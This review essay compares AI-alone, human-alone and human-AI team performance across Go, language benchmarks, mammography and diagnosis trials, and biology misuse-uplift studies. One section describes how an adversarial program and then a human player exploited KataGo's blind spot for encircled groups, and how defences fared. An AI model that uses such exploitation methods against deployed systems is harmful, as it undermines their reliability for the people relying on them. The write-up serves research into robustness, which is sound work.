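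KataGo may also overrate players who trained with similar engines, just as Rybka might have overrated the freestyle teams that used it. Results from other measures are more mixed. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) calculated how strongly the outcome in one part of the board depended on the other parts in professional games from 1980 to 2026. Players kept more of the board unsettled after AlphaGo, but this trend had begun after 2008, when programs were still much weaker than professionals. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) concludes that AI's disruption of opening play was modest and brief when set against four centuries of games.

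All these professionals played without help, so the rise was in the human-only score, f(0, L). A trial that compares people with and without AI would miss this kind of benefit, because both groups would already have learned from AI.

### An amateur beats a superhuman engine

KataGo's results put it well above the best human Go players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it. Engines like KataGo learn by playing against themselves, but this program played thousands of games against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. Its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's.

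The attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring and capture it whole. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring.

An engine's strength depends on how much it searches, measured in "visits", roughly the number of positions it considers before each move. At 4,096 visits, already enough for superhuman play, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games to the attacker. At 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

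By Elo's formula, winning 97.3% of games would put the attacker about 620 points above KataGo. But the attacker was terrible at ordinary Go. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice player, beat it in both games recorded on the project's page *Human games*. No single rating scale can represent these results, because the attacker beat KataGo, engines like KataGo beat professionals, and a novice beat the attacker. KataGo's rating was based on its results against opponents trying to play good Go, and nobody had tested it against opponents who weren't.

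Another of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, studied the attacker's games and tried the trick himself. He was a strong amateur, one level below the top amateur rank according to a *Financial Times* report quoted by the American Go Association. With no computer help during play, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program, the strongest then available on a public Go server. In the fifteenth he captured the ring but lost on points. He also won after giving the program nine free stones at the start. A top professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

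The attacking program had found the weakness, but Pelrine was apparently better at exploiting it in a different engine, Leela Zero. Without retraining, the program won only 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero. Pelrine won 6 of 9, though Leela Zero was searching about a tenth as much in his games. He had understood the idea of the ring, whereas the program had learned to exploit KataGo in particular. Under the usual rule, these were wins for an unaided human because the machine had helped him before the games, as Joel Benjamin had helped Deep Blue.

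KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but retrained attackers still won. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and also put one through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns learning.

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
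|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more of the same training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with examples of newer attacks | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows involve different attackers, so they do not form a trend. The defences made attacks harder and less reliable. But a separate attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits, after less than 5% as much training as the defender. An engine that Tseng and colleagues built on a different kind of neural network also lost to the ring trick.

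"Superhuman" fairly describes KataGo's average play, but it would mislead a buyer who expected the engine to avoid every mistake a person would avoid. A person who knows about rings could stop KataGo from losing a ring of stones, so people could still help a Go engine years after 2016, at least against opponents who knew how to exploit this weakness.

### Language tests with a human score to beat

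Go already had human players to test machines against, but builders of language benchmarks had to find people for the comparison. From 2019 they routinely published a human score beside the models' scores.

GLUE, released in 2018, combined nine existing tests of language understanding, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Nangia and Bowman (2019) added a human score in *Human vs. Muppet*. They briefly trained paid online workers, took the majority answer of five people, and called the result a conservative estimate. Models passed that score within months. Researchers had already prepared a harder replacement, SuperGLUE, on which BERT, a leading model of 2018, initially scored nearly 20 points below people.

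| Test | Released | Human baseline | First model above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | April 2018 | 87.1 | Mid-2019 |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 89.8 | January 2021 |
| MMLU | September 2020 | 89.8 (estimated) | December 2023 |

MMLU, built by Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. They reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 got 43.9% right and online workers 34.5%, while random guessing would get 25%. The expert score of 89.8% that models later had to beat was their estimate, not the result of testing a group of experts. They used 95th-percentile scores from real exams where they had them and made an educated guess where they did not.

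In December 2023, Google announced that Gemini Ultra was the first model to outperform human experts on MMLU, with a score of 90.0%. For this score, the model answered each question 32 times, and Google used the most common answer when enough of the attempts agreed. With the conventional method, it scored 83.7%, below both the experts and GPT-4's 86.4%. The claim that it outperformed experts therefore depended on the extra computing used for repeated attempts, and on a human score that nobody had measured.

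By 2026 none of the three tests could separate the best models. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024) estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors, so the last few points on that test mean little. Researchers have kept building harder tests with human baselines, but models have caught up faster, as they did on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026.

None of these three language benchmarks included a score for a person using a model. GLUE's baseline came from a team, but all five members were people.

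In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) made a different criticism, that researchers had treated ImageNet and GLUE as measures of general progress in vision and language. They compared these benchmarks to a museum in a children's book about Grover, the *Sesame Street* character. The museum claims to contain everything, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Any dataset is finite, they argued, and reflects where its builders got the material and what they found convenient to score. GLUE's builders chose its nine tasks from the tests available, and had no theory implying that those tasks added up to understanding language. Raji and colleagues wanted benchmarks tied to specific, stated tasks, along with other methods such as audits and error analysis.

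Models' scores on different tests tend to rise together, so a high MMLU score is some evidence that a model will do well on other exam-style questions. It is much weaker evidence of how well the model will help a nurse or an accountant.

### Definitions of the goal

Researchers also defined the goal of AI as machines doing work without people. A survey of AI experts in 2012 and 2013, available as *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), asked about machines that could carry out most human professions "at least as well as a typical human". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) deliberately raised the standard, requiring machines to do all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The latest version, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), defines "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and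 more cheaply than human workers", and tells respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption".

OpenAI's 2018 charter similarly defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without outperforming people at every task, but not if it needed a person to guide it.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy proposed the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not depend on autonomy, and he meant it to include systems that lack many human abilities. If scientists with AI tools made discoveries fast enough to transform the economy, those tools would count, even if they could do nothing alone.

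Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses two scales. The first ranks performance against skilled adults, from "competent" at the 50th percentile to "superhuman" above everyone. The second ranks how people use the system. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) summarises its first four levels as a tool for minor sub-tasks, a consultant that people call on, an equal collaborator, and an expert that leads the work while people give feedback. The top level is a fully autonomous agent.

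The second scale includes teamwork in the definition, but partly as a stage on the way to autonomy, since Morris and colleagues expected greater capability to make higher levels possible. The performance scale puts work that a computer passes to human helpers at level 0, "No AI". *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates capability from autonomy more completely by treating autonomy as a design decision. Developers could give the same agent the same request, for a report on the economic effects of AI, and vary how much the user takes part, so an agent that consults its user may be just as capable as one that doesn't.

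### How the definition changes the forecast

Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks that each take the same time. Machines can do 19 of them alone by 2030 and the last by 2045. The survey's definition requires every task, so its date is the latest one:

T = max(t₁, t₂, …, t₂₀) = 2045

In 2030, though, a worker would need only a twentieth as much time for each piece of work. If the machines were fast and needed no checking, that worker could produce up to 20 times as much. A similar change across the economy would be transformative, and it would come 15 years before unaided machines could do the whole job. The survey's milestone could also come first, if machines could do all 20 tasks in 2030 but laws or costs kept firms from using them.

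Real forecasts are sensitive to much smaller changes in wording. In 2023, the 1,714 researchers who answered a question about when machines would be able to do every task together forecast a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the year before. Other respondents to the same survey answered a question about every occupation, and their combined forecast was 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

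The phrase "better than human workers" also leaves open whether those workers have AI. If they don't, a machine qualifies once f(K, 0) exceeds f(0, L). If they do, it qualifies only once f(K, 0) matches f(K, L), when a person no longer adds anything. In chess, these two readings give dates at least ten years apart, because human-engine teams still had a clear advantage over engines alone a decade after Deep Blue's win.

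## 1998 to 2026: trials that compare people, machines and teams

In June 1998, the US Food and Drug Administration approved a program to help radiologists read mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. A radiologist would still decide which women needed more tests, so the agency had to know how well radiologists did with the program, which it could not learn from the program's score alone. Medical researchers have since compared doctors with and without AI in trials with as many as 100,000 patients, and some have also tested the AI alone.

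### Mammograms with a computer's help

The program, ImageChecker, marked suspicious areas on the image. A radiologist read the mammogram first, then switched on the marks and looked again. According to the FDA (1998), routine screening missed about 20 cancers in 100, and in half of those cases radiologists had overlooked visible signs. In studies of the program, radiologists found about 80 cancers in 100 without it and almost 88 with it, an uplift of about 8 points. The FDA based its approval on the manufacturer's clinical studies of more than 40,000 mammograms.

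American radiologists used such software for fewer than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. In 2002 Medicare, the government health insurance for older people, raised its payments for computer-aided readings, and by 2008 radiologists used the software for 74% of screening mammograms among Medicare patients. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) put the cost at more than $400 million a year.

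By then, two large studies had looked for the benefit in ordinary practice. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) describes the first, in which Joshua Fenton and colleagues examined 429,345 mammograms from 222,135 women. Seven of the 43 facilities had adopted the software between 1998 and 2002. Radiologists using it called back 32% more women for further tests, and 20% more women had a biopsy, but early detection did not clearly improve. Fenton's team estimated that for each additional woman whose cancer the software helped find, 156 women were falsely recalled and 14 had an unnecessary biopsy.

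Lehman and colleagues studied 625,625 digital mammograms from 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more practice with the software. The mammograms came from 323,973 women, and 271 radiologists read them. The radiologists found 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without it, and correctly cleared about 91.5% of healthy women either way. The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software found 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this comparison because it comes from a subgroup.

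Neither study assigned women at random, so the facilities that bought the software may have differed from the rest. But a real gain of 8 cancers in 100 should have shown up in so many mammograms. The most likely reason it didn't is the number of false marks. Lehman and colleagues calculate that the software would at best detect one more cancer per 1,000 women screened, and that to find it a radiologist would have to dismiss 2,000 to 4,000 false marks.

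They also criticise early laboratory studies that counted how often the software marked cancers on selected images. This count scores the machine alone, and a program can score highly by marking nearly everything. The FDA's figure of 88 was a team score, but it didn't hold up in practice either, so testing the team is not enough if the test is easier than the real work.

An English trial, *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), randomly assigned 31,057 women to have their mammograms read by two people, by one person with the software, or both ways. According to *Detecting and classifying lesions in mammograms with Deep Learning*, one reader with the software did about as well as two readers. Two readers normally find more cancers than one, so this result is hard to reconcile with the American finding that the software added nothing. The English trial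 had the stronger design, but it ran at only three centres, while the American data came from everyday work at 66.

### Sweden's trial of newer AI

In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast cancer screening from April 2021 to December 2022. In the standard kind, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, a newer AI program first gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The program also marked suspicious areas for them.

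In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Their main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers missed by screening and found before the next round or within two years. The detection figures come from an earlier analysis, which Sánchez (2026) reviews alongside the final results in *Augmentation or erosion?*

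| | Two radiologists | AI-supported reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. There were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it did. It did not measure deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, cites two non-randomised studies in which detection rose by 17% and 18% with AI, so AI probably does increase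 detection.

Studies of uplift usually give people the same amount of time with and without AI, but in MASAI the team of radiologists and AI did better with little more than half the reading. If extra reading helps at all, the uplift at equal effort would have been larger. The trial had no group whose mammograms the AI read alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed. A better program and using it to direct the radiologists' attention probably both contributed to the improvement over ImageChecker's generation, but the trial can't separate their effects.

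AI has also helped doctors find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during colonoscopies. Sánchez reviews a trial of 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with a program's help and in 40.4% without it.

### When the advice is wrong

These averages combine cases in which the AI was right with cases in which it was wrong. Sánchez describes an experiment that separated the two. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the researchers had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

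A program can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. In another experiment, ten British screening readers looked at 60 examinations with and without AI marks. Of the cancers that the AI had failed to mark, the typical reader detected 71% without AI and 39% with it. Both experiments included far more errors than a clinic would see, so they show how people can fail but are weak evidence of how often they do.

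Training may not prevent this. In a third trial in Sánchez's review, all 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat.

### Why the most accurate machine may not make the best team

A person can correct a machine's mistakes only if they have some idea when it will be wrong. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) describes a web game that isolates this skill. The player decides whether boxes on an assembly line are defective, and an AI makes a recommendation for each box. Accepting a correct recommendation earns 4 cents, accepting a wrong one costs 16 cents, and working out the answer without the AI earns nothing, so accepting makes money on average only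 if the recommendation is more than 80% likely to be right.

Suppose machine A is right on 90 boxes out of 100, and its ten mistakes follow no pattern. The player's best plan is to accept every recommendation, which earns 90 × 4 − 10 × 16 = 200 cents. Machine B is right on only 80 boxes, but all 20 of its mistakes are on the boxes with a red label. A player who has noticed this accepts the other 80 recommendations and works out the red boxes without help, earning 80 × 4 = 320 cents, so the team with the less accurate machine does better. But a player who has not noticed the pattern and accepts every recommendation from machine B earns 80 × 4 − 20 × 16 = 0 cents.

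Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, turned this idea into a way of training AI. In their model the AI gives an answer and a level of confidence, and the person either accepts the answer or solves the problem alone. A correct decision is worth 1 and a mistake costs β. Solving the problem costs λ in effort, and a person who does so is right with probability a. The person should accept whenever the AI's confidence is at least

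c = a − λ / (1 + β)

If the person is always right, and the team loses half a point for the person's effort and 1 point for a mistake, then c = 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. When the AI's confidence is below 75%, the person ignores it, so its accuracy on those cases makes no difference to the team. The usual training methods reward accuracy on every case. Giving up accuracy on the cases the person will solve anyway may help the team, if it makes the program more reliable on the rest.

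Bansal and colleagues showed that a less accurate program can make a better team. On an artificial dataset, training a simple program to maximize the team's payoff cut its accuracy from 85.8% to 69.3% but raised the average payoff from 0.593 to 0.654. The method did worse on four real datasets, which covered loans, credit risk, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The payoff predicted from the program's own confidence usually rose, but the actual payoff fell on all four. The experiments also used a formula that always made the best choice in place of a real person. The argument is sound, but in 2020 nobody had a reliable way to use it to build better teams.

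*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a battle game in which real people played with an AI that researchers had sabotaged. The AI stopped attacking in certain situations, for example when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. Players who understood the fault chose better when to use the AI, and could avoid triggering the fault by luring enemies out of that corner. Cramton and Stephen, the amateurs who won the 2005 freestyle chess tournament, had done something similar by studying which positions each engine judged badly.

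### A hundred experiments

The bird photographs at the start of this account come from a much larger body of evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues searched 5,126 papers for experiments that reported scores for people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106 such experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 comparisons. To combine the results, they used a standardised measure, g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a g of 0.5 is a difference of 10 points.

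On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the machine alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). With the same standard deviation, teams would score about 13 points higher than the person and about 5 points lower than the better of the two. The second difference, called synergy, varied greatly with the kind of experiment.

| Experiments | Synergy (g) | 95% confidence interval |
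|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better alone | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creating content is based on only 34 comparisons and could be zero, though it differs from the result for decisions by a statistically significant amount. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing a document or making a picture mixes parts that need a person's ideas with routine parts that a machine can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each did the whole task, and the person then chose between their answers. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Those teams had a small average gain, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

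Whether the people or the AI did better alone mattered most to how the team did. The same researchers repeated the bird experiment's procedure with fake hotel reviews, and the AI alone was right 73% of the time on both tasks. People alone got 81% on the birds and 55% on the reviews, while the teams got 90% and 69%. As an estimate of the team's accuracy, the AI's score was therefore 17 points too low on the birds and 4 points too high on the reviews.

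Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, offered an explanation in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*. People who are better than the AI at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust it. There is also an arithmetical reason. If a person settles every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin, the team will on average score exactly halfway between the two solo scores. To beat the better partner, the person has to improve on the coin by more than half the gap between those scores, so a wider gap requires better judgement. On the hotel reviews, a coin would have given 64%. People scored 69%, which was better than chance, but they needed more than 73% to beat the better partner. On the birds, a coin would have given 77%, and people needed only a little more than 81%.

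These experiments are a limited guide to current AI. The period they cover ended seven months after ChatGPT's release, and about 85% of the comparisons involved choosing from a fixed set of options. Vaccaro and colleagues could include only tasks that people and AI could each attempt alone, which leaves out anything that neither can do without the other. Experimenters also don't choose tasks in proportion to how often people use AI for them at work.

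Vaccaro and colleagues' October 2026 update, which covers generative AI, gives similar averages. Teams beat people alone by 0.53. In the minority of comparisons that also tested the AI alone, teams fell short of the better solo performer by 0.35. Newer AI has not removed this loss. The loss may even have grown, since teams do worst when the AI is stronger than the person, but the two estimates of it are too imprecise to show a change. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average predicts little about any particular team.

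### Doctors with language models

A small trial in late 2023 found a wide gap between a language model's score and the scores of doctors who used it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their normal reference works, and half could also use GPT-4. For each case they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose the most likely and proposed next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

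Doctors typically scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the cases to GPT-4 directly, it scored 92%. If the doctors had chosen at random, for each part of the answer, between their own answer and the one GPT-4 gave the researchers, they would have averaged about 83%. So the doctors with GPT-4 either did not get those answers from it or did not use them.

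Goh and colleagues think the wording of the questions may explain the result, since they had refined their own instructions to the model, while the doctors chose what to type. Lack of practice may also have contributed, as nine of the 25 doctors with access had used a language model at most once. Or they may have dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. The trial did not test any of these explanations. GPT-4's score of 92% does not mean it could have replaced the doctors, because other doctors had already interviewed the patients, ordered the tests and summarised the findings.

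In a trial by Bean and colleagues, published in 2026, chatbots that received medical scenarios directly did far better than members of the public who consulted them about the same scenarios. Someone describing an illness may not know which symptoms matter, but a model tested alone gets the full description from the start.

A second trial with doctors suggests that much of the loss is avoidable. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and marking scheme as Goh and colleagues but changed the procedure. A member of the research team showed the 70 doctors how to paste the whole case into a customised version of GPT-4. The model gave its own assessment and could show where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor's. One group saw the model's assessment first. The other wrote down their own answers, then consulted the model and revised them.

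| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Coin toss | Team | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 64 | 69 | −4 |
| Birds | 81 | 73 | 77 | 90 | +17 |
| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74 | 92 | 83 | 76 | −16 |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, doctor first | 75 | 87 | 81 | 82 | −5 |
| Diagnosis, Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75 | 87 | 81 | 85 | −2 |

The uplift rose from 2 points to somewhere between 7 and 10, depending on whether the AI's own score was 87%, as the paper's results say, or 90%, as its summary says. Kasparov had claimed that a better process could matter more than a better player or machine, and this is much stronger evidence for part of that claim than one chess tournament. It isn't proof, because the second trial took place a year later, with different doctors who had probably used AI more, and nobody randomly assigned doctors to the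 old procedure or the new one.

In the version where doctors went first, Everett and colleagues also noticed that the model's assessments seemed to be influenced by the doctors' answers, even though they had instructed it to assess each case independently before considering those answers. This could make the model less useful as a second opinion, because it might repeat the first. Even so, the doctors' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the model and fell in only 12.

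Other trials also show gains over people alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to treat patients, often with no single right answer, and those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without. How a model presents its advice also matters. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared doctors who read radiology cases with GPT-4's help and attributed differences in their results to the format of its explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues had found no overall benefit from adding explanations, but the experiments they combined mostly tested older systems, and an average over all kinds of explanation could hide the benefit of a good one.

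Medical trials in which the team beats the AI are harder to find. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who had live AI help with the AI alone and found no significant difference. The margin of error was wide enough that either could have a considerable advantage.

Outside medicine there are clearer cases of synergy. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working alone answered 55.5% of questions correctly, and people working with the model GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o alone. The people working with it improved on their solo scores even on questions that the AI could not answer alone, so they were not simply copying it. *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* describes a game in which players try to guess a hidden word and see the best guess so far. Groups that mixed people and AI beat groups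 of only people and groups of only AI. Combining different AI systems produced some of the same benefit, which suggests that people helped partly just by guessing differently.

### When a solo score is too high or too low

A machine-only score is most likely to overstate what a team will achieve when the machine is better at the task than its user, the user makes the final decision, and good advice is hard to tell from bad. Diagnosis with GPT-4 met all three conditions. The score is also too high if the test supplies information that users would have to find and pass on themselves, as patients do. In these conditions the team usually does worse than the machine alone, though it may still do much better than the person alone. In Vaccaro and colleagues' first analysis, the AI helped people most when it was better than they were (g = 0.74), but the team also fell furthest short of the AI in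 those cases.

Testing a machine alone is likely to understate what a team can do when people have information the machine lacks, can recognise its mistakes, or can divide the work so that each does what it does best. Sánchez suggests that the effort of checking explains why AI has helped more with scans than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at it, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The number of checks also matters. Each mark made by the older mammography software was easy to check, but there were thousands of them for every cancer. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports a similar difficulty at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. An early assistant based on a language model led to some improvements in care, but Penda still had to find a way to interrupt clinicians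 at the right moments without tiring them with alerts.

Solo scores can also exaggerate the difference between two models. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, GPT-4o far outperformed Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, when each worked alone, but the gap narrowed sharply when people used them. A firm that pays more for the top-scoring model may therefore gain less than the benchmark scores suggest.

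The solo score is the right measure for AI that works without a user. Sánchez cites a trial in which a program screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, and no specialist checked its results. It detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease. Patients screened in similar conditions would get that same performance.

The human-only score can change as well. Professional Go players played better unaided after studying with engines. Doctors may have got worse. Working without AI, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection program, and in 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez warns that a different mix of patients could explain the drop. But if relying on AI does weaken doctors' skills, later trials will show a larger uplift partly because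 the doctors without AI have got worse.

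## 2023 to 2026: misuse risk and what AI adds to a person

AI companies want their models to add as little as possible to what someone trying to make a biological weapon can do, the opposite of what a hospital wants AI to do for its doctors. A language model cannot buy equipment or handle a test tube, so a person who misuses one this way works with it as a human-machine team. The danger therefore depends on uplift, the difference the model makes to the person's chances of success.

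### Thresholds worded as help to a person

Several AI companies publish risk thresholds, levels of capability at which they say they will add safeguards or stop. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July 2026 has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background. The second is about new kinds of weapon. A model crosses it if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs no longer needs to recruit one of the few hundred specialists in the world who could otherwise do the work.

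OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rules out deploying a model with "High" capability until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* warns that models could "help people with minimal expertise to recreate biological threats" or assist highly skilled people. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the biological danger in terms of what a model adds to a person's abilities, whereas Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is partly about whether models could replace its researchers.

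Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", and the size of any uplift also depends on what the person would have used instead. For new kinds of weapon, Anthropic suggests comparing with a world where people have only the best AI models of 2023. Reflection, which developed the model Beam, used a much more recent comparison. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether Beam helped novices more than a rival model, Kimi K3, did. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release adds to the models people can already get, but it can miss the combined effect of several releases. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chances by 20% over the one before, each release would look minor, but together they would raise those chances by about 150%.

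### Why companies tested with questions

Measuring uplift requires human participants and months of work, so companies relied heavily on question-and-answer benchmarks. They reasoned that a model could not substitute for an expert if it knew less than one.

The best-known example is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could look things up, but could not ask colleagues or a language model. They averaged about 22%.

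In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to Luca Righetti of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. (The 94% is the share of experts it beat. It did not get 94% of the questions right.)

Even before that, a score below the experts' was less reassuring than it seemed. Novices with internet access later scored about 5% on the test, so a model that scored 15% could have given a novice useful advice even though it did worse than the experts.

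Once models outscored the experts, the test could no longer rule out the danger, but it could not establish it either. The benchmark measures f(K, 0), what the model can do alone, for answering questions. For laboratory work, f(K, 0) is zero unless the model controls a robot, so the score is weak evidence of f(K, L), what a person can do with the model's advice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested this with people. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. They worked in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the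 other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

Participants worked alone, with low-risk materials, on five tasks that represent skills used in virology. They received safety training and four hours of practice with language models, but no instructions for the tasks. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, and the staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI. Both precautions matter because one of the trial's funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

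That measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% would finish with the internet alone and 27% with AI. Both predictions were too high, but the one for the group with AI was much further off.

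So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence against a moderate effect. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

On smaller measures, the AI group did somewhat better. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in one of the core tasks, which 69% of people completed with AI and 55% without it (P = 0.059). People with AI also completed that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because anyone who gives up early also misses every later step.

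Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks and estimated that AI would make a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It is still probably the best summary of the trial. AI most likely helped a little, may not have helped at all, and is unlikely to have tripled a novice's chances.

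Between the second week and the last, participants with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger gains in work that novices could do entirely on a computer. They gave eight sets of biology problems to 57 people with little or no biology experience, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest set. Some participants could use several leading models, and the rest had only the internet.

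Accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as "4.16× more accurate", and others have repeated the figure, but 4.16 is the ratio of the odds of a correct answer, which were about 1 to 19 without AI and 1 to 4.6 with it.

On the virology test, novices scored 28% with AI and 5% without it, while experts scored 22%. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores.

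The models often did better still without the novices.

| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) | 0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% | −24 |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% | −18 |
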